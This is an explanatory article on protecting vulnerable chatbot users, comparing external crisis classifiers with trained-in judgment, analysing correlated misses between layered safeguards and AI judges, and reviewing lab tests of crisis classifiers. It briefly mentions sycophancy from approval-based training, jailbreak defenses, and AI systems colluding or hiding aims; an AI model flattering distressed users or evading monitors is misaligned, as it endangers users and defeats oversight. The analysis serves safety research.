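# External Classifiers and Trained-In Judgment in AI Systems That Talk with Vulnerable Users

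## The two approaches and how they work

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write a fitting continuation of whatever a person types. Most people use them for code, homework, letters and everyday questions. But people also turn to them when they are suicidal or losing touch with reality, and young teenagers ask them questions they would rather not ask an adult. A poor answer in these conversations can do lasting harm.

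Developers protect vulnerable users in two main ways. An external classifier, also called a guardrail or a wrapper, is a separate model or filter that scores messages or replies and triggers an action outside the main model, such as showing a helpline number. Trained-in judgment is the main model's own learned ability to notice risk and choose a fitting reply. The large chatbot companies use both, so the practical dispute is over how far each can be relied on.

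### Who is vulnerable, and how many people that is

A vulnerable user is a person at raised risk of harm from a conversation. The risk can come from suicidal thoughts, an eating disorder, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions), emotional dependence on the chatbot or young age. Some of these last for years and others for a single night, so the same person may be vulnerable one day and not a few days later. Anthropic graded vulnerability in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025, using a scale that runs from a stable person with good support to acute crisis or imminent danger. Vulnerability was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations, moderate in about 1 in 55 and mild in about 1 in 40.

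*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together.

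OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the small percentages from October had held, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Outsiders cannot check these estimates, and OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit indicators, so it leaves out anyone who only hints at suicide. Researchers still cite the 0.15% figure, as in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

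A newer estimate from outside the companies varies widely with the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They found that an identifiable real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem in 0.21% of conversations, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all. People whose chats end up in a public collection may differ from ChatGPT's users at large, but that would not explain the gap, since both counts come from the same conversations.

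Surveys produce much larger numbers because they ask whether a person has ever done something. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of adolescents and young adults said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody about it. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gathers surveys of adults in which 24% to 47% had used language models for mental health support. Most of these people are not in crisis, so a safeguard has to pick out the few who are from the many who are anxious before an exam or sad about a breakup. Anthropic found in 2025 that 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations were affective, a category made up mostly of interpersonal advice and coaching.

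### One message through a classifier

A traveler with jet lag and a person planning an overdose might both ask, "How many of my sleeping pills can I take at once?"

A classifier handles the message in four steps, which the invented numbers that follow illustrate. First, the developer decides whether the classifier receives the latest message alone, the last few turns, or the whole conversation so far. Many safeguards use only a small part of the conversation. Anthropic wrote that its own safeguards operate mainly on individual exchanges and can therefore miss patterns that build up over time.

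Next, the classifier gives that text a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, for how strongly it resembles the risk cases the classifier learned from. The pill question gets 0.35. The system then compares the score with a threshold the developer chose in advance, and acts only if the score is higher. With a threshold of 0.5 nothing happens, but with a threshold of 0.3 the system goes on to the last step and carries out whatever action the developer attached to a detection. The classifier has no way to ask the person what they meant.

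The action matters as much as the score, and the common actions differ in whether they change the reply. A banner shows crisis resources (helpline numbers, links or directions to human help) beside or above the conversation but leaves the model's reply as it was. If the model has answered the pill question with a dangerous number, that number is still on the screen. A block withholds the reply or replaces it with a fixed message. Routing also changes the reply, because it passes the conversation to a different model when a detector fires.

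Human review comes after the reply and does not change it. OpenAI (2025) described using automated systems and human reviewers together to identify and block harmful material, with classifiers assessing text, images and audio in real time. People read far more slowly than classifiers, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

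A detection can also trigger a message to someone outside the conversation, though this doesn't change what the chatbot writes to the person in distress. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's receive safety notifications from ChatGPT in limited high-risk situations, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was adding notifications related to eating disorders. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" whom adult users can name in advance.

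### Counting the mistakes

A classifier's recall is the share of real risk cases that it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real risk cases. A developer who lowers the threshold for flagging a case raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

When what a classifier is looking for is rare, it can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. McBain and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings of 370 conversations. It had caught 87% of the conversations about mental health and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. A crisis classifier with the same two rates might be applied once a week to each of a million users, of whom 0.15% would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, by OpenAI's estimate.

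| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real risk | 1,305 | 195 | 1,500 |
| Harmless | 49,925 | 948,575 | 998,500 |
| Total | 51,230 | 948,770 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1,305 of the 1,500 people at risk, a recall of 87%. It also flags 49,925 of the 998,500 people who are not at risk, a false-positive rate of 5%. Its precision is therefore 1,305 out of 51,230, or about 2.5%, which means it flags about 38 people who are not at risk for every one who is.

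McBain and colleagues reported a precision of 67% for their classifier, which differs from the precision in the table almost entirely because the target was more common in their sample. Their figures imply that roughly one in ten conversations in the checked sample concerned mental health, whereas the target in the table applies to fewer than two users in a thousand. Their classifier looked for a topic rather than a crisis, so the table uses its rates only as an illustration, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier. For even half of the flags in the table to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall nearly fortyfold, to about 0.13%.

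In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI compares the same problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. The problem is worse for a classifier that scores single messages, because the signs are rarer at that level. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

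How many false positives a developer can accept depends on the action. Fifty thousand unneeded banners per million users would be a nuisance that each user can dismiss, but blocking that many replies would ruin the product for people who were asking about a novel or a sick friend. At ChatGPT's size, the same rates would send about 46 million people a week to human reviewers, more than any team could handle. A low threshold therefore suits a mild action, while a severe action needs a high threshold, which will miss more of the people the action is meant for.

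### The same message through a trained model

With no classifier in place, the pill question goes straight to the main model, which generates a reply word by word without having to produce a risk score or compare one with a threshold. Each word depends on the whole conversation so far, up to the limit of what the model can take in. If the user wrote ten messages earlier that she had been giving her things away, that sentence is part of the input when the model answers the pill question.

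OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives this as the reason for training the model to use context: a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. (OpenAI also supplies the model, in rare high-risk cases, with short notes about earlier conversations.)

A well-trained model can adjust its response to the apparent risk. It might answer the bare question by saying that the prescribed dose is the limit, suggesting a pharmacist, and asking whether the pills have stopped working. After the remark about giving things away, it might leave out every quantity, ask plainly whether she is thinking about suicide, offer crisis resources, and continue the conversation. It can also ask a question and change its approach based on the answer.

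Training makes all of this more likely but does not guarantee it. OpenAI acknowledges that in rare cases its models may not behave as intended. Like a classifier, a model can miss a person at risk, or it can treat a harmless question as an emergency and refuse to answer. But the developer has no single number to adjust, as there is with a classifier. Making the model more cautious about pills means changing its training or its instructions and then testing what else has changed.

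### How developers train judgment

The basic method is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for good answers. For a prompt like the pill question, the model writes several candidate replies and people choose which they think is better. Developers commonly use these choices, called human preference data, to train a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer. The second model then scores the main model's answers over many rounds of practice. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the main model's internal parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The result counts as trained-in judgment rather than an external classifier because the second model is used only during training, not when a user later types the question.

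In a December 2025 account of how it protects users' wellbeing, Anthropic said it defines an appropriate answer using both such preference data and data it generates from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character, with in-house experts advising on sensitive conversations. User approval alone is a poor guide. Anthropic studied conversations from December 2025 and older ones that users had rated, and found that exchanges with moderate or severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average. A model that learned only from approval would drift toward sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, which is especially dangerous for someone with delusions.

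Written behavior guidelines give the training a more specific target. OpenAI publishes a general document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. It also builds detailed guides, called taxonomies, that explain what a sensitive conversation looks like and describe ideal and undesired replies. More than 170 clinicians supported the work that OpenAI reported in October 2025; some wrote ideal responses and others rated the models' responses. Clinicians' agreement on whether a reply was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%, so even a model trained perfectly on these guidelines would sometimes give an answer that a competent psychiatrist would mark as wrong.

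Deliberative alignment goes further by training a model to reason over written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI uses it for its reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before responding. Given the pill question, such a model would recall the rules on self-harm and check the conversation for signs that they apply before answering. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reports that in the company's testing, these models apply safety guidelines more consistently and better resist prompts designed to trick them. The extra reasoning makes users wait noticeably longer for an answer.

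Older safety training tended to teach models to either comply or refuse. Under safe completion, the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest with care. For the pill question, the model could explain why doubling a dose is risky and whom to call, without saying how many pills would kill. The method suits ambiguous messages well because it gives the jet-lagged traveler useful information without telling someone in danger what a lethal dose is.

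Developers can also use what they learn from real conversations to train new models. Anthropic studied the personal guidance people sought from Claude in March and April 2026 and used the findings to create training data for two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in conversations about relationships, and the improvement extended to other subjects. A classifier built to detect suicidal messages does not provide a similar added benefit to a user with an eating disorder.

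### Instructions that sit between the two

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation starts. It is separate from both the model's training and any external classifier. The developer can change it without retraining the model, as with a classifier, but it works only through the model's own reply, as training does. An instruction to offer a helpline to anyone in crisis doesn't help the person asking about pills unless the model recognizes that she may be in crisis.

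Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude.ai and says they include guidance on handling sensitive conversations. It leaves them out when it tests how Claude responds to messages about suicide and self-harm, in order to see the model's underlying tendencies. The tests score Claude's behavior on single messages and, in multi-turn tests, over whole conversations. These scores describe the trained model but not quite the product, which also includes the system prompt and the classifier.

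### How Claude and ChatGPT combine them

Claude.ai uses training, a system prompt and a classifier together. The classifier is a small model that scans active conversations and triggers a crisis banner when it detects a possible need for support. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm describes deliberately broad detection that covers people who may be expressing suicidal thoughts, people asking how to help somebody else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. The banner will therefore also appear for a novelist or a worried sister, which means that, in the terms of the table, Anthropic has accepted lower precision in exchange for recall.

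Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page for users, comes close to saying that the company would rather offer support when nobody needs it than miss someone who does. The banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly." It leads to helplines in the user's region, which Anthropic takes from a directory kept by the organization ThroughLine, or to a tool from the nonprofit Koko for writing a short safety plan. Users can dismiss the banner. Once it has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours, however the conversation develops. Anthropic sends no conversations to the helplines or to Koko, so users have to contact a helpline themselves.

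Meanwhile, Claude writes its own reply, and its training is supposed to lead it to respond with care and suggest human help whether or not the banner appears. According to the protocol, the detection system is part of Anthropic's consumer application. A company that builds its own chatbot on Claude would therefore get the trained behavior with the model but would have to add its own crisis banner.

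Anthropic responds much more harshly to signs that a user is a minor. Claude.ai is for adults only, and classifiers flag an account for review when its user says in conversation that they are under 18. Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

OpenAI's routing connects the two approaches differently. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that when its system detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. The detector is separate from the model that was answering, but the reply then depends on another model's trained-in judgment. Later that month Willison (2025), who writes a blog about language models, reproduced a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on how the test version worked. The system chose a model for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would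 say which model was active if the user asked. Someone might therefore get an answer about pills from one model and an answer about the weather from another in the same conversation.

By October 2025, OpenAI was routing sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning models. GPT-5 Instant was faster, and OpenAI had updated it to deal better with distress. ChatGPT's chat tab moved to GPT-6 models in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The entry on that move does not mention routing, so it is unclear how much of the 2025 arrangement remains.

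The two designs fail in different ways. On Claude.ai, the classifier and the model work side by side, so if one misses the risk in the pill question, the other may still show the user a helpline. If both miss it, nothing happens. This is a joint miss, a risk case that every safeguard in a system fails to catch. With routing, the safeguards work partly in sequence. The better-prepared model can help only if the detector fires first. If it doesn't, the response depends on the original model's judgment.

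## Theory: when two safeguards miss the same case

Developers add a second safeguard hoping it will catch what the first one missed. Engineers call this defense in depth, and many picture it with James Reason's Swiss cheese model. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes it, each barrier between a hazard and a person is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm follows only when the holes line up.

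The numerical argument for layering safeguards is that their miss rates multiply if they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. Suppose a classifier misses 15% of the people at risk and the chatbot's own judgment misses 10%. If these failures are independent, only 1.5% of those at risk get past both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail on the same occasions.

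Few people who recommend layers of safeguards work out which of these situations they are in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related criticism, that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer helps.

### The exact joint miss rate

When two safeguards judge the same input, the share of risk cases that both miss is:

joint miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

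The classifier's miss rate, which is one minus its recall, is p₁, and the model's is p₂. The correlation between their misses is ρ (rho). It is zero if the misses are unrelated, positive if the two safeguards tend to miss the same people, and negative if each tends to catch the people the other misses. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, and multiplying ρ by it converts the correlation into a share of cases.

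In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this formula to defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The formula holds regardless of why a safeguard fails, because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. When ρ is zero, it reduces to simple multiplication.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 people at risk, using the invented miss rates of 15% and 10%. In every column, the classifier misses 150 people and the model misses 100, and only the number missed by both changes.

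| | Independent (ρ = 0) | Partial overlap (ρ = 0.4) | Complete overlap (ρ ≈ 0.79) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both miss | 15 | 58 | 100 |
| Only the classifier misses | 135 | 92 | 50 |
| Only the model misses | 85 | 42 | 0 |
| Both catch | 765 | 808 | 850 |

The square root is about 0.107, so at ρ = 0.4 the correlation adds 4.3 percentage points to the original 1.5. The joint miss rate is then about 5.8%, nearly four times what it would be if the safeguards were independent. It can never exceed 10%, because everyone who gets past both safeguards must get past the model. That limit also keeps ρ from exceeding about 0.79 here, whereas two safeguards with equal miss rates could reach a correlation of 1.

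A correlation of 0.4 is plausible for two AI systems. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested AI judges that decide whether to block the actions of other AI systems. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43.

Multiplying the two miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the safeguards are better. Suppose each safeguard misses only 1% of cases. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.01% of cases, or one case in 10,000. At ρ = 0.4, the joint miss rate is about 0.41%, roughly forty times as high.

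### What a second safeguard adds and costs

A second safeguard still helps when its misses are correlated with the first's. In the middle column of the table, the model catches 92 of the 150 people the classifier misses, or 61%, compared with 90% of at-risk people overall. The same is true of medical tests. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests are positively dependent, the second catches a smaller share of the infected people the first one missed. A second safeguard adds nothing only if it misses everyone the first one missed. With complete overlap, the classifier misses everyone the model misses, so adding it catches nobody new, but adding the model to the classifier still catches 50 more people.

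Adding a second safeguard reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, because a pair misses a person only if both miss, while either one can raise a false alarm. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) work through this trade-off for rapid Covid tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. If a doctor treats either positive result as an infection, two tests that each catch about 70% to 75% of infections together catch 92.1%, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. A third test raises these figures to 97.5% and 1.3%. The calculation assumes that the tests err independently, which the same paper shows can be badly wrong. Across 36 pairs of antibody tests, infected people tested positive on both tests an average of 1.42 times as often as independence predicts.

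False alarms are a larger problem in a chatbot because so few users are at risk. In the earlier example of a million weekly users, 1,500 were at risk. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of the harmless users and the model wrongly treats 3% of them as being in crisis. If those errors are unrelated, 7.85% of harmless users trigger at least one false alarm. At ρ = 0.4 for misses, adding the model's judgment to the classifier would catch about 138 more people at risk and cause about 28,000 more false alarms, or roughly 200 for each additional person caught.

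The combined false-alarm rate is lower when both safeguards wrongly flag the same people. If the classifier has already flagged every user not at risk whom the model misjudges, the combined rate stays at 5%. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, includes separate covariance terms for misses and false alarms. A developer therefore has to measure overlap separately among people at risk, where it increases misses, and among everyone else, where it reduces false alarms.

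All of this applies to safeguards that can act alone. If a second safeguard has to confirm the first, as when human reviewers check accounts that a classifier has flagged as belonging to minors, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more cases. If the classifier flags 85% of minors and reviewers confirm 90% of those, the system catches 76.5% of minors.

Routing doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because its safeguards work partly in sequence. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the formula describes safeguards that judge the same input in parallel, but in a sequence one safeguard may change what the next one receives.

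The developer also has to decide what counts as a miss. If a crisis banner appears above a reply that states a lethal dose, the classifier has caught the case and the model has failed. Counting that as a success gives a lower joint miss rate than requiring a safe reply. Yang had to make a similar choice about whether passing a dangerous action to a human counted as catching it, and that choice reversed five of the study's conclusions.

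### Separately written programs that failed together

Long before chatbots existed, software engineers argued over whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The claim that this method is very reliable depends on separate teams making unrelated mistakes.

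In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

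Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher could not explain them. Several students forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times. Every time the second failed, the first did too, so the overlap was complete, as in the last column of the table.

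The programs were short and written by students, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other tasks. A recent repetition with AI coding agents makes the result harder to dismiss. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents using models from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the trial cases. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Using models from different companies or different programming languages did not eliminate the shared failures. The most widespread mistake was a geometric shortcut that works for some triangles and fails for others.

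Redundancy helped in both experiments. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of programs and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. More than half of the original failures came from a single bad program, which two good ones can outvote. But a majority vote can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share. A crisis classifier and a chatbot can each act without a vote, but combining them still removes only the errors they don't share.

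### Why isolation does not produce independence

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain how programs can fail together even if their programmers never influence each other. Their review starts from a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. In this model, the difficulty of an input is the probability that a randomly chosen program written for the task will fail on it. Two separately written programs fail independently on any given input, but not over the whole range of inputs, because a failure by one suggests that the input was hard and that the other is more likely to fail too. The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty.

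The same reasoning applies to people in crisis. Suppose nine in ten people at risk say so plainly and one in ten only hints at it. Each safeguard misses 5% of the plain cases and 55% of the hints, or 10% overall. If the misses were independent, both safeguards would miss the same person 1% of the time. Instead, both miss 3.25% of people, almost all of whom only hinted. The correlation between the misses is 0.25, even though the safeguards in this invented example share no data, policy or developer. It would be zero only if every case were equally hard, which Littlewood and colleagues consider very unlikely in real problems.

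Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, show how shared failures can be made less likely. They extend the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, so that a case may be hard for one method and easy for the other. The covariance between the two sets of difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be smaller than the variance or even negative.

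Now suppose a tenth of people at risk reveal it gradually over many messages. A classifier that receives only the latest message misses 55% of them, while the model, which receives the whole conversation, misses 5%. Another tenth hide the risk inside a long role-play. The model stays in character and misses 55% of them, while the classifier misses 5%. Each safeguard misses 5% of everyone else. Each still misses 10% overall, but both now miss the same person only 0.75% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

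This is the strongest theoretical reason to combine a classifier with trained-in judgment instead of adding another classifier of the same kind, but the theory does not show that real safeguards differ in this way. Littlewood and colleagues write that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also warn that pairing a good method with an unusual but much less accurate one can be worse than using two copies of the good method. Yang's results give some support for pairing unlike mechanisms, since a filter made of fixed text patterns and an AI judge together missed close to the share of cases that independence predicts. But a crisis classifier that is itself a language model has more in common with a chatbot than such a filter does.

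### What a classifier and a chatbot can share

The most obvious shared cause is a common base model or common training data. If a developer makes its crisis classifier from a small version of its chatbot, both may fail to recognize an expression for suicide that was missing from the original training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Because these figures cover only cases where both models were wrong, they don't measure how often that happens and cannot supply a value for ρ. They do suggest that buying a classifier from another company would remove only part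 of the overlap.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as causes. But forecasting exaggerates the effect of shared training, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, whatever their training.

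A shared written policy can cause both safeguards to miss the same case even if each works as intended. Suppose the policy defines risk as an explicit statement of suicidal intent. If a developer uses that definition both to label the classifier's examples and to reward the chatbot's replies, both learn to overlook someone who writes that her family will soon have one less thing to worry about. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused the shared faults they found. However, Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared faults in their own study to an ambiguity about how to measure angles, and policies on human distress leave far more room for interpretation than rules about angles.

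The experts who apply the policy can also pass on their own blind spots. If the same small group of clinicians labels the classifier's training messages and rates the chatbot's replies, any sign of risk the group overlooks will be missing from both the labels and the ratings. Clinicians often disagree about these conversations, so separate groups would at least make different mistakes. Using the same group to label the final test is worse, because they will label the overlooked case harmless and the results will not show that both safeguards missed it. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models. For the same reason, agreement between a classifier and a chatbot is poor evidence that both are right.

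Better labels cannot help if neither safeguard receives the necessary information. The person asking about sleeping pills may have written about giving her things away in a different conversation a week ago. A 13-year-old may never mention school or age. If both safeguards receive only the current conversation, both may treat the question as ordinary. Developers can address this cause directly by giving at least one safeguard a longer history or information about the account, though this uses more of the user's private data.

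Some cases remain hard even with all the available information. A person who has decided to hide a plan may write exactly what a curious person would write, and an experienced counselor reading the conversation might miss it too. Researchers have trouble separating this kind of difficulty from the other causes of shared misses. Yang could attribute from 32% to 62% of the overlap between AI judges to difficult cases, depending on how the study measured difficulty and defined a miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that difficulty explained much of the overlap among jailbreak defenses, and could not show that pairing particular mechanisms explained the rest. The distinction matters in practice because new data or a different base model can reduce overlap that comes from shared origins but can't make an ambiguous message clear.

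### Shared failures among alignment methods

Dung and Mai ask the same question about methods for aligning AI systems, or making them behave as people intend. Their October 2025 analysis draws on the existing literature to judge which of seven conditions could cause each of seven methods to fail. One condition is that a system behaves well in training but badly in unfamiliar situations. Another is that judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

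The methods that fit most easily into current practice share the most weaknesses. Dung and Mai consider training on human feedback vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the same five also threaten training on AI feedback and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three methods rely on general training followed by fine-tuning. Methods that depart further from that sequence have different weaknesses but are expensive or unproven. Only one of the seven methods avoids the risk of bad behavior in unfamiliar situations. It is a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, and no chatbot company uses it to answer people in distress.

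The theory applies best to trained-in judgment itself. A developer may train a chatbot on human preferences and then on AI feedback about how it should treat someone in crisis, but these two rounds of training are not independent safeguards. Both could fail when a user expresses despair in an unfamiliar way.

The analysis is much less informative about adding a classifier. Dung and Mai limit it to methods that work through training and design, and exclude monitoring, the category that includes crisis classifiers. They call the excluded approaches promising additions because they differ so much from the methods studied. Several of their conditions, such as AI systems colluding or hiding their aims, concern catastrophes caused by very capable systems and have little to do with a missed hint about suicide. They also describe their judgments as exploratory and do not measure any correlations.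 Their work gives developers a reason to check whether a classifier and a chatbot fail on the same people, but it cannot replace a test that runs both on the same conversations and counts the people both miss.

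## Laboratory tests of crisis classifiers: accuracy, speed and cost

The calculations above used invented miss rates. Several research groups have measured real ones by running crisis classifiers on messages that clinicians had labeled. The tests are small, and most of the messages come from psychologists or language models simulating users in crisis. They still show how much crisis classifiers improve on general safety filters, and how many false alarms remain.

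### Psychologists in the role of patients

The most realistic of these tests comes from the health company Sword Health. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) sorts user messages into three categories. A message is safe if it shows no imminent risk, even if it describes depression, an old trauma or "drowning in work". The self-harm category covers direct and indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, including questions about methods. Harm to others covers threats against identifiable people and the abuse or neglect of dependents. The last two are separate because a suicidal patient needs a safety plan, while a credible threat may oblige the clinician to protect the people at risk or report the threat. The scheme has no category for psychosis, eating disorders or emotional dependence, so it covers only some vulnerable users.

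To build the test set, ten licensed psychologists played patients, such as a young professional or a married electrician with children, in 25-minute chats with an AI therapist. Three other psychologists labeled all 1,134 user messages in 67 of the conversations. They could read the conversation up to each message but not the chatbot's reply to it. By majority vote, they judged 3.7% of the messages (about 42) risky, split almost evenly between self-harm and harm to others.

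All three raters agreed on 94.4% of the messages. This kind of percentage overstates reliability when nearly every message is safe, because raters who label most messages "safe" will usually agree. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.57.

Farinhas and colleagues had few real crises to train on, so they made synthetic ones. One language model played a patient in one of about 300 scenarios, and another played the therapist. A third model read each finished conversation and labeled the patient's messages. Of the 5,812 labeled messages, 38% were risky, about ten times the share in the test data. The researchers used these messages to retrain Qwen3Guard, a family of general safety classifiers, in versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B).

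They compared the result with Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before classifying a message. They gave both models the three categories in the instructions. Qwen3Guard can't take custom categories, so it used its own. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random risky message higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

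| Classifier | AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% recall | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |

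At 90% recall, MindGuard 8B wrongly flags about 34 of the 1,092 safe messages, compared with 72 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 92 for the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard 120B. Qwen3Guard, the classifier from which MindGuard 8B was trained, would flag about 164. Retraining on a few thousand artificial messages therefore seems to have helped more than size, although part of the gap between MindGuard and Qwen3Guard comes from Qwen3Guard's different definition of risk.

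The poor result for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B may be due more to the scoring method than to the quality of its verdicts. Farinhas and colleagues took each classifier's score from the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe" in its verdict. When a model reasons before giving a verdict, that probability may already be close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold would change few classifications.

The ranking of the top classifiers is fragile because the test has only 42 risky messages, so one extra miss lowers recall by more than two percentage points. Only about 20 of those messages concern self-harm. The researchers also set each threshold using the test messages, whereas a developer has to choose one before seeing the messages it will apply to. Finally, psychologists played the patients. They know what risk sounds like and may have expressed it more recognizably than a frightened 16-year-old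 would.

### An easier test and a harder one

Verily, another health company, built a filter for a wider range of crises. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a GPT-type language model with detailed instructions. The first stage checks whether a message shows a crisis, and the second sorts flagged messages into types that include suicide, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders, substance misuse, abuse, neglect and violence toward others.

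Language models wrote the 1,800 test messages, half of which were crisis messages, and two clinicians checked the labels. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and raised 7 false alarms, for a recall of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The second stage was less accurate, getting at least one category wrong for 88 of the 898 messages it received.

These numbers look far better than MindGuard's, but the test was much easier. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright. The harmless ones were about topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results, so even a filter that detected only strong emotion might have done well. MindGuard's test requires a classifier to tell a despairing message from a dangerous one, which a chatbot used for emotional support has to do routinely.

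Nelson and colleagues also ran the filter on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from an NVIDIA safety dataset. Recall barely changed, at 98.2%, but the false-positive rate rose to 14.1%, nearly eighteen times the rate on Verily's own messages.

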